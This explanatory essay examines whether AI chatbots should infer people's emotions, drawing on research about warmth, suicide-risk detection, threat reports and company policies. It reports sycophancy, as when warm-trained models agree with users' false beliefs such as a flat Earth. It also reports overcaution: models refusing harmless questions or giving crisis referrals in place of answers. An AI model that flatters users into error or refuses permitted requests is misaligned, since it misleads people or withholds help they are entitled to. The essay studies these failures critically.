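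People seem to value having their feelings named, at least by other people. In *Emotional Acknowledgment*, Yu, Berg and Zlatev report six studies in which remarks such as "You seem upset" increased trust in the person who made them. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the studies included a field study of hospital employees and experiments with videos of two actors in a workplace break room. The effect was stronger for negative emotions. The researchers argue that such a remark signals a willingness to spend time and effort on the other person, and that people think acknowledging a negative emotion takes more of both.

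A chatbot gives up very little by saying "You seem upset". If people trust a speaker because of what the speaker gives up to say this, they should trust a chatbot less than a person. If they respond to the phrase out of habit, they may trust the chatbot more than it deserves. We can't tell from the six studies which will happen.

People may also like models' relationship advice, but their satisfaction doesn't show that the advice is right about an absent partner. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes experiments in which participants rated relationship advice by people and by language models. After seeing the results of the first experiment, the researchers predicted that participants in the second would be more satisfied with the models' advice than with people's, whoever they believed had written it. Models also tend to take the user's side. *Verbal tics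 in frontier language models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The man's own guess may be no worse than the model's. He knows how she usually writes, and models were no more precise than people who resembled the author. A model can help by suggesting a reading he hasn't considered. If it only restates any hostility in his account more calmly, he becomes more confident without learning anything new.

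Grief is the most persuasive example. Suppose someone writes, "My mother died this morning. How do I cancel her phone contract?" A bare list of steps would be cold. A model could add "I'm sorry about your mother," which responds to the death without claiming anything about the writer's feelings. "You must be devastated" is a guess about those feelings, and it could be painfully wrong if the writer feels relieved after a long illness, or feels nothing yet. A model can therefore be kind with much less attribution than the argument implies.

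### Does warmth make models less accurate?

Even kindness may have drawbacks. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real chatbot conversations and told it to keep the facts unchanged. According to the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the instructions also called for "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings.

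The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They added an emotional remark to some questions and a false belief to others. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
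| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and an expression of deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives another example. Most models describe the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack as a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing an "interesting response".

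Retraining in any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. Telling models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They trained three small models on versions of 15,870 conversations from the same source, including one that left the tone of the answers unchanged. Training on the unchanged answers often lowered scores as much as training on warm ones. A DeepSeek model's mathematics score fell by .27 with unchanged answers and by .23 with warm ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B's score on common misconceptions fell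 by .09 either way. Warm answers did lower Llama's and Qwen's trivia scores more than unchanged ones.

The two results may be compatible, because the cold-training test used larger models and any retraining may harm smaller ones more. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave their warm models a general knowledge test, only the smallest got clearly worse. Warmth training seems able to reduce accuracy, but a drop after such training doesn't prove that warmth caused it. The effect of persona also varies by model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when they played more agreeable characters, while one showed a moderate opposite tendency.

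Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user was pressing a doubtful opinion, and warm for emotional support. This made Llama resist agreeing with the user on 9.6% of test questions, up from 3.7%, but it still gave in on about 90%.

These experiments say little about whether models can recognise sadness. The users stated their feelings openly, so a warm model could be right about the sadness and wrong about the Earth. The case for attribution survives, provided that a model's view of how someone feels doesn't change which facts it gives them. (None of the experiments by Ibrahim's or Shi's team covered the current leading models.)

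### The attribution nobody can correct

Shi and colleagues also added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to ordinary test questions. The remarks often made the models more honest and slightly less sycophantic, but accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of six comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from .43 to .29 before any extra training, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering.

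Silent attribution is a separate problem because people are unlikely to notice it and so can't correct it. Someone who asks a medical question and gets a helpline number can guess what the model assumed about them. If the model had only simplified its answer or left out a frightening statistic, they would probably never know.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to state such assumptions by describing the most likely states of mind behind users' messages. When users asked for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation". Human annotators gave GPT-4o's best descriptions an average of 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, although the annotators were not the users who had written the messages.

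A model might produce such a description on request without having used it in its replies. The researchers therefore trained probes to predict the assumption scores from Llama models' internal activity, then changed that activity while the model was writing:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **h** is the model's internal state, **v** is the probe's direction for an assumption such as "this user wants emotional support", and *α* sets how strongly to add or subtract **v**. Adding the direction for emotional support made replies more validating, and adding the one for "this user wants information" made them less so. Adding the direction for "this user wants objectivity" unexpectedly made replies more evasive. The experiment is good evidence that something linked to these assumptions affects the replies, but Cheng and colleagues accept that the directions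 may partly capture features of the wording.

They also tested whether the assumption fits people who write to chatbots. For 48 messages that implicitly sought validation, annotators answered 94% of the time that someone writing to another person mainly wanted reassurance or emotional support. When annotators imagined sending the same messages to an AI system, the figure was 58%. For 50 posts asking whether the poster had behaved badly, the figures were 68% and 54%.

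One group judged what the asker was seeking and the other said what they themselves would expect, and this slight difference in the questions could explain some of the gap. More than half still expected comfort from the AI, so a model that assumes people want comfort will often be right. But the remaining 42% or 46% expected information, and they may get reassurance without knowing why.

Having a model write down its assumptions before it replied sometimes made the reply more sycophantic, so for this to help, users would need to see the assumptions and be able to change them, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. But the sensor experiment shows that people may adopt a machine's account of their feelings when they see it. Showing what the model assumes about the help someone wants seems safer, because people can correct "I've assumed you want reassurance" without deciding whether they are anxious.

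Silent attribution also makes the case against attribution harder to put into practice. A developer could train a model never to say "you're upset," and the model could still answer as if the user were upset. If the user weren't, they would get the same mistaken reply but be less likely to notice the mistake.

### The user, the absent partner and the workforce

When the model is talking to the person who wrote the words, the two cases mostly agree. Both allow the model to work out what the user is asking for and to take "I'm hurt" at face value. The case against forbids overruling "I'm not angry", and nothing in the case for requires it. They disagree about unprompted remarks such as "you sound frustrated". The defender can point to the studies of trust and to how easily the user can object, and the critic to the power of suggestion. Much depends on what the remark is for. If a user has chosen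 a file layout, their mood is irrelevant to the next step. (Possible suicidal intent changes the balance, because silence may then be the more dangerous mistake.)

The disagreement is sharpest over the absent partner. The man has asked for help and will form a view anyway, but the woman wrote to him, not to a chatbot, and can't reply. The arguments on both sides allow the model to explain how the message reads and which readings are possible, and neither side's arguments support telling him that she is punishing him. The two sides disagree about statements such as "she's probably angry". If he says that she has written the same words in five earlier quarrels, his account gives the statement some support, but there is no other evidence for it. The case against attribution is stronger here unless the model makes clear that it is relying on his account.

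The case for attribution is much weaker when an organisation scores its staff. The employees haven't asked anyone to interpret their feelings, and the objections about privacy and manipulation are strongest here because the employees' manager has power over them.

Labelling customers' emotions is harder to judge. A company that transfers apparently angry callers to a human may be helping them, and a calm caller transferred by mistake loses little. If the company used the same label to decide who gets a refund, a mistake would cost the customer money, and an accurate label could help the company identify customers who will give up without a refund.

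## Suicidal intent and threats: when missing a sign is costly

The mistakes discussed so far might start a quarrel or lose someone a refund or some privacy. When a person is thinking of suicide, a model that misses the signs may lose a chance to save a life. That risk is the best reason for a model to act on a state of mind the person hasn't named.

Critics of attribution can accept much of this argument, because a model can act on a suspicion without asserting it. It can ask "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" without claiming that the person is, and the person can say no.

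### A stated plan, a hint and a score

Some users state a plan directly, such as "I'm going to end my life on Friday". Taking this seriously means accepting the user's own report, as with "I'm hurt". The model still has to allow for the possibility that the user is quoting a song, writing a story or passing on a message from a friend who may be in danger.

Other users hint at suicidal thoughts without stating an intention, as in "They'd all be better off without me." People also write such things when they are exhausted or ashamed. Clinicians use the term passive ideation for a wish to be dead or not to exist without a plan to bring it about.

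A statistical flag comes from software that combines many weak signs over a conversation, such as poor sleep, a lost job and a remark about finding a new home for the dog. The user may not have written any single sentence that a model could quote as the reason for the flag, so it is hard to explain or dispute.

Earlier messages can also change what a later one means. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the mental health chatbot Ash who explained a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later sent only the code, a separate safety program did not react, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave the user crisis resources.

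### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 users is suicidal in a given week, and that a detector catches 90% of them and clears 95% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not suicidal | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or about 1.8%. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to the curt reply, but the base rate is much lower. An alarm still raises the probability that someone is suicidal about eighteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.8%.

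An explicit plan is much stronger evidence because few people who aren't suicidal write one. If 30 of the 100 suicidal users stated a plan, and 1 in 10,000 of the other users wrote something that looked the same, about 75% of those messages would be genuine. But a system that waited for explicit plans would miss the other 70 suicidal users.

Whether a 1.8% chance is enough depends on what the system does next. A response is worth making if

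$$p \times B > (1-p) \times C$$

where *p* is the chance that the person is suicidal, *B* is the good the response does if they are, and *C* is the harm it does if they aren't. The detector raises more than 55 false alarms for every true one, so *B* has to be more than 55 times as large as *C*.

| Response | If the person is suicidal | If the person is not |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle question | May lead them to talk and accept help | Brief surprise or irritation |
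| Message to a friend they chose | Someone they trust gets in touch | Embarrassment, a worried friend, lost privacy |
| Police visit | May prevent a death, but may also frighten them | Fear, possible detention for assessment, reluctance to confide again |

Asking a question easily passes this test because it does little harm and could do a great deal of good. Sending the police to 5,085 homes to reach 90 people fails it. If a visit did five times as much good in a real emergency as harm in a mistaken one (an invented ratio), the chance of an emergency would have to be above about 17% to justify a visit. An explicit plan, at 75%, would meet that threshold, but the detector's alarm, at about 1.8%, would not.

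Asking a question also produces new evidence. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* describes four short questions for people aged 10 to 21, beginning with whether they have recently wished they were dead. Judged against a longer questionnaire, the four questions identified 96.9% of those at risk and correctly ruled out 87.6% of the rest. If they worked as well on the 5,085 flagged users, about 87 of the 90 suicidal users and 619 of the others would screen positive. A flagged user who screened positive would then have about a 12% chance of being suicidal, up from 1.8% before screening. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people flagged by mistake are likely to be unhappier than average.

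A patient who denies having suicidal thoughts may still have them. According to *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, some patients are ambivalent about disclosing suicidal thoughts, and some who have decided to attempt suicide do all they can to hide it.

### Predicting suicide

Real programs for predicting suicide do worse than the invented detector. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, most of which used health records rather than conversations. In studies that followed a group of people over time, the programs identified 45% of those who later died by suicide and classed 95% of the rest as low risk. At the average suicide rate in these studies, 0.7%, about 6% of the people classed as high risk would die by suicide.

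How often a high-risk label is right depends heavily on the group being assessed. Spittal and colleagues calculated how a program of about this accuracy would perform in other groups. In the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide each year, 0.1% of its high-risk labels would be right. Among people who had just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, the figure would be 17%. Both estimates may be too high, since only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

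The programs were no more accurate than the risk questionnaires clinicians have used for decades. Clinicians using their own judgment also miss many people who later die by suicide. *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* (McCabe, Garside and colleagues, 2016) cites a British inquiry which found that most people who died by suicide had been judged "low risk" at their last contact with mental health services.

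That finding is weaker evidence against clinicians' risk classifications than it sounds, because the low-risk group is usually much larger. Suppose clinicians class 500 of 10,000 patients as high risk, and 2% of these die by suicide, compared with 0.2% of the other 9,500. The high-risk group has ten times the risk, but 19 of the 29 deaths are in the low-risk group.

Even people's own statements are a limited guide to who will die by suicide. Mad in America's *Meta-Analysis Finds Asking About Suicidal Thoughts Does Not Predict Suicide* quotes a 2019 analysis by McHugh and colleagues, who concluded that suicidal thoughts are "not sensitive enough" to be much use on their own as a screening test. More detailed questioning produced more false positives.

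These results would undermine a chatbot's claim to predict who will die by suicide, but it only needs to recognize when someone may be in distress now and respond well. Spittal and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals assess the needs of everyone who comes in after self-harm and offer them all effective aftercare, instead of reserving it for those with a high risk score.

### Does asking do harm?

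The evidence suggests that asking someone about suicide doesn't put the idea into their head, though many people, including some professionals, fear that it could. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking. In eight studies, *What's the harm in asking?* compared people who were asked with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or distress.

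Being asked about suicide may even benefit the people most at risk. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomised trial by Gould and colleagues in which school students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely than others to report suicidal thoughts afterwards. Among students with depression, substance use or a previous attempt, those who answered the questions reported less distress than those who did not.

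Repeated questions seem safe for most people too, although *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* mentions a few participants who reacted badly. The main uncertainty is whether these findings apply to chatbots. The researchers asked patients, students and volunteers who knew they were taking part in an assessment. Someone who mentions a bad week while asking for help with a spreadsheet may find the same question jarring, but that gives little reason to think the question is dangerous.

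### How well language models grade the signs

A system that reacts in proportion has to tell passive ideation from an active plan. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested this on 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels:

- Indicator: the post mentions suicide but shows no clear risk to its author.
- Ideation: the author is in serious distress or wishes to be dead, but has no plan.
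- Behaviour: the author is considering a method or has access to one.
- Attempt: the author describes a past or imminent attempt, or says goodbye.

OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content that breaks a platform's rules, separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 of .86. But its average F1 across the four levels was only .40, because it classed too many posts as attempts, including 69 of the 123 behaviour posts. Claude Haiku 4.5, working from the psychiatrist's definitions, averaged .56. Claude Fable 5, a larger and more capable model, did no better, averaging .52. No method scored above about .32 on ideation, the level where a hint such as "they'd be better off without me" would usually belong.

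One psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the models' instructions and all the labels, so the scores measure agreement with one expert reader. Two colleagues relabelled 20 of the posts, and the three readers' labels for a post never differed by more than one level. Nobody asked the posters what they intended or found out what happened to them. Every post came from a forum about suicide, so the test cannot show how often the systems would raise false alarms in ordinary conversation.

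Chatbots have also had trouble with intermediate risk when answering questions. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide, graded by experts for risk, to three chatbots 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions directly, and none of the three chatbots answered the most dangerous ones. For the questions in between, how often the chatbots answered did not clearly depend on the risk.

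Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. GPT-5 answered high-risk questions directly less often than medium-risk ones, as it should (34% of the time versus 62%). GPT-5.1 did the reverse (79% versus 69%). The test included only five high-risk questions, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

The same researchers, most of whom work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Ash's safety program had detected possible suicide risk or self-injury in 456 of them. A language model flagged another 344. Clinicians read these and found no sign of either in 264, but confirmed 80. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80, and the other three involved self-injury.

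So about three-quarters of the additional flags were false alarms, even on a service for people seeking mental health support. The safety program also missed at least 15% of the real cases, and more if some of its 456 detections were wrong. The clinicians did not read the roughly 19,200 conversations that nothing had flagged, so the true number of missed cases could be higher.

### Noticing is not enough

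A model can recognise a risk and still respond badly. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test with simulated users in which an AI judge rated chatbots 90 times on whether they had checked for risk. In half of these ratings, the judge found a high potential for harm because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. The judge's ratings generally agreed well with clinicians'.

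A chatbot may also become less likely to invite a person to keep talking as signs of suicide risk accumulate. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played clients who revealed one risk factor per message, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt. The open model OLMo-2-32b nearly always expressed sympathy, but it invited the client to keep talking in only 14% of its replies. By the seventh message, it was about 16% as likely to do so as at the start. Missed signs don't explain this drop, because the model acknowledged the risk more often as the conversation went on.

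In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) separated recognition from response more directly. They gave eight models real posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They either told the model what kind of post it was, gave it instructions that clinicians had helped write, did both, or did neither. Labelling the post made models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer. The instructions made replies safer and reduced refusals. Another language model judged the replies, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The result suggests that better detection will achieve little unless developers also train models how to respond.

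### What OpenAI counted and what companies changed

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Krishnan and colleagues put the first group at more than 1.2 million people a week.

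OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs and used them to analyse real traffic. It called the result an initial analysis that might change materially, and explained that a system must accept some false positives to find a useful share of rare cases. It did not publish the system's error rates. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users who showed no such signs, two-thirds of the 0.15% of users it flagged would be mistakes. Missed cases would raise the true figure. The estimate shows that the problem is large, but it is not a count of suicidal people.

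OpenAI had already said in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its seriousness. It also said it was working on ways to respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another. In September 2025 it began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). This routing is a silent attribution of the kind discussed earlier, though a fairly harmless one if its only effect is a more careful answer.

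The October update also changed the default model. In a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77%, according to the company's automated grading. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they rated, which suggests that there is often no single right answer, even for experts.

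OpenAI also lets parents receive alerts about acute distress on a teenager's linked account. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who can choose another adult to be told if the user seems to be in serious danger. If software detects a possible danger, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. The notice gives only the general reason for concern and includes none of the user's conversation with ChatGPT.

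This design suits the software's weak signal, which by itself triggers only a message to the user. The nominated person hears about it only after a human check, and the user has agreed to this in advance. The design can't help people who have nobody to nominate, though, and some of them may be at particular risk.

Slingshot AI's response is more limited. When Ash's safety program confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's next few replies more closely. According to Krishnan and colleagues, a California law has required operators of companion chatbots since January 2026 to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods and to refer users who express it to crisis services.

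### Threats of violence

Threats are harder to interpret because threatening words and violent plans often occur separately. Someone who writes "I'm going to kill him" about a flatmate who finished the milk is expressing annoyance, while a person with a real plan may never threaten anyone. A woman who pastes in a threat she has received is the potential victim, but a system that reacts only to the words could flag her as the danger. Reacting only to the words also makes models refuse harmless questions about killing a computer process.

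People planning serious attacks are also likely to be far rarer than people with suicidal thoughts. If one user in a million were planning a serious attack, the detector from the earlier example would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million users and still have a 10% chance of missing the attacker.

A case in Canada shows how much harm can follow a missed warning. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed it and banned the user but did not tell the police. In February 2026, police alleged that the account's 18-year-old owner had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

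Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's test for contacting the police. OpenAI had since relaxed the test, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, the company would report the same account to the police. OpenAI also discovered that the ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT, because the attacker had used a second account.

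The case is strong evidence that the old test could miss a killer, but much weaker evidence about how strict the new one should be, because the letter doesn't include the number of similar accounts that belonged to people who never hurt anyone. A looser test will catch more attackers, but it will also send the police to more people who were venting or writing fiction.

Asking is less useful for threats against others than for suicide. A question such as "do you mean that literally?" can clear up a joke, but someone who plans to attack others has good reason to lie. The people in danger haven't agreed to the risk and can't be consulted, so overriding a user's privacy is justified on weaker evidence than if only the user were at risk. Human review before any report is therefore essential, even though it failed in this case.

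### False alarms, lost trust and surveillance

Krishnan and colleagues warn that excessive responses can lead to an unwarranted psychiatric evaluation or take away a place where someone felt safe to talk. Too many alarms also exhaust the reviewers who are meant to catch the real ones. Defenders of detection can reply that these objections apply mostly to severe responses. A mistaken question does little damage as long as the model accepts the answer and returns to what the user wanted.

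The risk to trust is harder to dismiss. Judd and colleagues point out that people who seek support from chatbots often say they value the privacy and lack of stigma. If they learn that a dark remark can bring the police, some will stop making such remarks, and the system will lose the evidence it needs. None of the studies described here measured how often this happens. A company can reduce the risk by saying in advance what it will report and to whom, as OpenAI does with trusted contacts. Refusing to talk about suicide would not solve the problem, because a person who is refused may also stop confiding.

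Finding the one user in a thousand who needs help means analysing everyone's conversations, which raises a privacy objection. A chatbot has to process each message to answer it anyway, so asking the user a question within the conversation adds little surveillance. The objection becomes serious when the result leaves the conversation and goes to a reviewer, a stored profile, a parent or the police. An alert to parents may protect some teenagers but expose those whose distress is about their parents. A record that someone once seemed suicidal could also harm them years later if an insurer or employer obtained it. Saving lives justifies detecting the danger and responding to it, but it doesn't justify keeping the label for other uses. The same limit applies to the EU's safety exception for emotion recognition at work.

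## How a model can describe, hedge, ask or decline

When the man pastes his partner's "Fine. Do whatever you want" into a chatbot, it can do more than say "she's angry" or refuse to answer. The table lists six kinds of reply, starting with the one that claims the most about her.

| Reply | Example | What would make it a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Flat verdict | "She's angry with you." | She isn't angry |
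| Reading with rivals | "She may be annoyed, or she may not mind. If she usually writes more than this, annoyance is likelier." | The true explanation is a third one |
| Description of the wording | "It gives you permission, but it reads as resigned." | Most readers would take it differently |
| Advice that suits every reading | "Before you decide, ask her whether the dinner matters to her." | The advice backfires under one of the readings |
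| Question | "Does she often text like this?" | No answer he gives would change the reply |
| Declining | "I can't tell from this how she feels." | The message did contain enough to tell |

A good reply often combines several of these. In the reply that offers rival readings, the most useful part is the sentence about how she usually writes, because he can check it and the model can't. Rival readings need some support. For example, nobody can rule out from five words that she is planning to leave him, but mentioning it would frighten him without helping him decide anything.

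A model can help without deciding how someone feels by giving advice that suits every reading of their words. OpenAI (2025) gives a similar example in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and the assistant replies that some people believe in it and some don't, because the user may be a child, or a parent with a child listening. An adult who wanted a straight answer gets a vague one, and replies of this kind are often vague because they have to leave out anything that would be wrong under one of the readings.

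### Three replies to the same message

Suppose first that the woman is the user, and she types "Fine. Do whatever you want" after a coding assistant has asked her three times which file layout she prefers. The assistant could reply:

> I'll use the flat layout, since it needs fewer changes. If you'd rather have nested folders, tell me and I'll switch.

This reply treats her words as permission, states the choice so that she can correct it, and doesn't mention her mood. If the repeated questions seem to have been a nuisance, the assistant can add "Sorry for asking three times", which apologises for something that happened and makes no claim about how she feels.

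A fourth question would make sense only if a wrong guess were hard to undo, such as if the new layout meant deleting her old folders. OpenAI asks its models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should describe those in Rochester, New York, and mention that it can cover another Rochester. If a user wants a Valentine's card for her husband, it should ask what she has in mind, because a generic card would be little use to her.

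Now suppose that the man is the user and has explained about the dinner and the match:

> She's giving you permission, but the message sounds resigned. She may be annoyed, or she may not mind and was just in a hurry. If she usually writes more than this, she's more likely to be annoyed. You could reply, "I'd like to watch the match, but I'll come to dinner if it matters to you. Does it?"

If she is annoyed, the suggested text makes it easy for her to say so. If she doesn't mind, she only has to send one more message, and if she wants an evening alone, she can tell him. The text could still go wrong if she feels that she has already answered. He also shouldn't send it unless he is willing to miss the match.

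If he adds that she wrote the same words in five earlier quarrels, the model can go further and say, "Going by what you've told me, she's probably annoyed again." With the opening phrase, the model reminds him that the evidence is his own account. If he asks "Why is she punishing me?", the model should question whether she is punishing him before it offers reasons, because listing reasons would assume that she is.

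In the third case, an employer uploads a year of staff emails and asks for a ranking by loyalty. In one of the emails, an employee has answered a manager's question about the rota with "Fine. Do whatever you want." Here the model should decline:

> I won't rank your staff by loyalty from their emails. "Fine. Do whatever you want" could come from someone who agrees, is fed up or is in a hurry, and a ranking would mark down a named person based on a guess. If you're worried that people will leave, I can draft an anonymous survey about the rota and other working conditions.

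Hedging wouldn't solve the problem, because a ranking gives every employee a position, even those whose emails contain no evidence either way. A warning in the covering note does little to protect the employee ranked last once a manager has sorted the spreadsheet. The survey is better because employees answer for themselves, although in a team of four their answers may not stay anonymous.

### Hedges that inform and hedges that protect

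Here are two hedged answers to the man's question:

> It's impossible to know how another person feels. She may be upset or she may not be, and every relationship is different.

> She's probably annoyed, since you say she normally sends jokes. But a bad day at work would explain it too. Has she mentioned one?

The first answer protects the chatbot and its developer from blame because it can't be wrong, but it would fit any message from anyone. The second could be wrong, but it tells him which explanation is more likely and why, and gives him something to check.

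A hedge can also fail because people drop it. A user who reads "She might be a little annoyed" may take it as a polite way of saying that she is angry, then tell her that even the chatbot thinks so. A model can make this less likely by including the doubt in the claim itself. "Annoyed or just busy" is harder to repeat as a verdict than "annoyed" with a reminder three sentences later that AI makes mistakes.

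OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" rather than percentages, unless someone asks for them. Avoiding percentages suits claims about feelings, because "70% angry" sounds like a measurement that nobody has made. But one reader may take "might" to mean one chance in ten and another an even chance. "More likely than not" is still conversational and leaves less room for misunderstanding.

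### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* already listed default behaviours that included asking clarifying questions, expressing uncertainty and assuming that users have good intentions. In the Model Spec's 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI explains that the last of these means the assistant should generally assume a user has goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and a weak preference for kindness and truth. This assumption attributes intentions to users before they have written anything, and without it a model would have to treat every request as suspect.

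The same document gives reasons why a definitive answer may be impossible, and two of them, "subjective experiences" and "private information", apply to the partner's state of mind. In one of the sample conversations, which is similar to the dinner case, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. In the approved reply, the assistant tells him it can't predict how she will respond and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. In the rejected reply, it assures him that she will forgive him if he is truly sorry.

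But in the approved reply, the assistant also imagines that the user is feeling "uncertainty, guilt, or even fear", though he has mentioned no feelings. OpenAI therefore accepts a guess about the user, who can object to it, but rejects a prediction about someone absent. On balance, the arguments for and against attribution support that distinction. Still, the guess adds little, because the reply also asks whether he would like to talk about how he feels, and he could have answered that without a list of emotions.

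Elsewhere, OpenAI treats a much smaller assumption as a mistake. If a user asks what questions to put to "my nurse" before a procedure, the assistant should not refer to the nurse as "her". The assumption wouldn't badly mislead anyone, but the assistant has no basis for it and doesn't need it. Telling a user "You sound frustrated" is also often unfounded and unnecessary when they only want a file layout.

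The rules on uncertainty and clarifying questions have the lowest level of authority in the Model Spec, so a user or a company building an app can override them, even implicitly. For example, a company building a relationship app could tell the model to give blunt verdicts. Under a stricter rule, an assistant may advise a user who is having trouble with a peer, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative to settle the matter.

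OpenAI has since changed the document, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A December 2025 update added principles for teenagers. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which should help with questions such as "Why is she punishing me?" According to the same notes, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to detect signs of distress more accurately. The company thus wants its models to be generally cautious about inferring what people feel but alert to distress, which is reasonable when missing it could lead to a death.

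Anthropic relies less on specific rules. *Claude's new constitution*, which introduces the document that guides the training of Anthropic's Claude models, explains that the company now prefers to give reasons so that the models can exercise judgment in new situations. The constitution includes advice on "balancing honesty with compassion and the protection of sensitive information". In the dinner case, honesty rules out false confidence about her feelings, compassion affects how the model talks to him, and her feelings are sensitive information about someone who isn't there. Anthropic leaves the model to judge how to weigh these against one another, and acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution.

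### What the usage policies forbid

Usage policies govern customers, and they restrict the employer more clearly than they restrict the man. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from using its services to infer an individual's emotions at work or in education, except where necessary for medical or safety reasons. The rule isn't limited to biometric data, so an employer who analyses only the words of staff emails may be outside the EU's ban, as the European Commission reads it, and still break OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's help page for customers, *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*, also lists the EU's ban without mentioning biometric data.

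Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes further by not limiting its ban to work and education. It prohibits building or supporting "emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer a person's emotions, with the same exceptions for medical and safety reasons. (The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.) Read literally, this would cover a shop that uses Claude to find angry customers. But the rule is in a section on surveillance, censorship and law enforcement, and that section allows analysis that is aggregated, anonymised or done with the individuals' consent. A man who asks about one text message is hardly building a system. It is less clear that the policy would allow an app that scored partners' messages every day, because the user would have agreed to the analysis but the partner would not.

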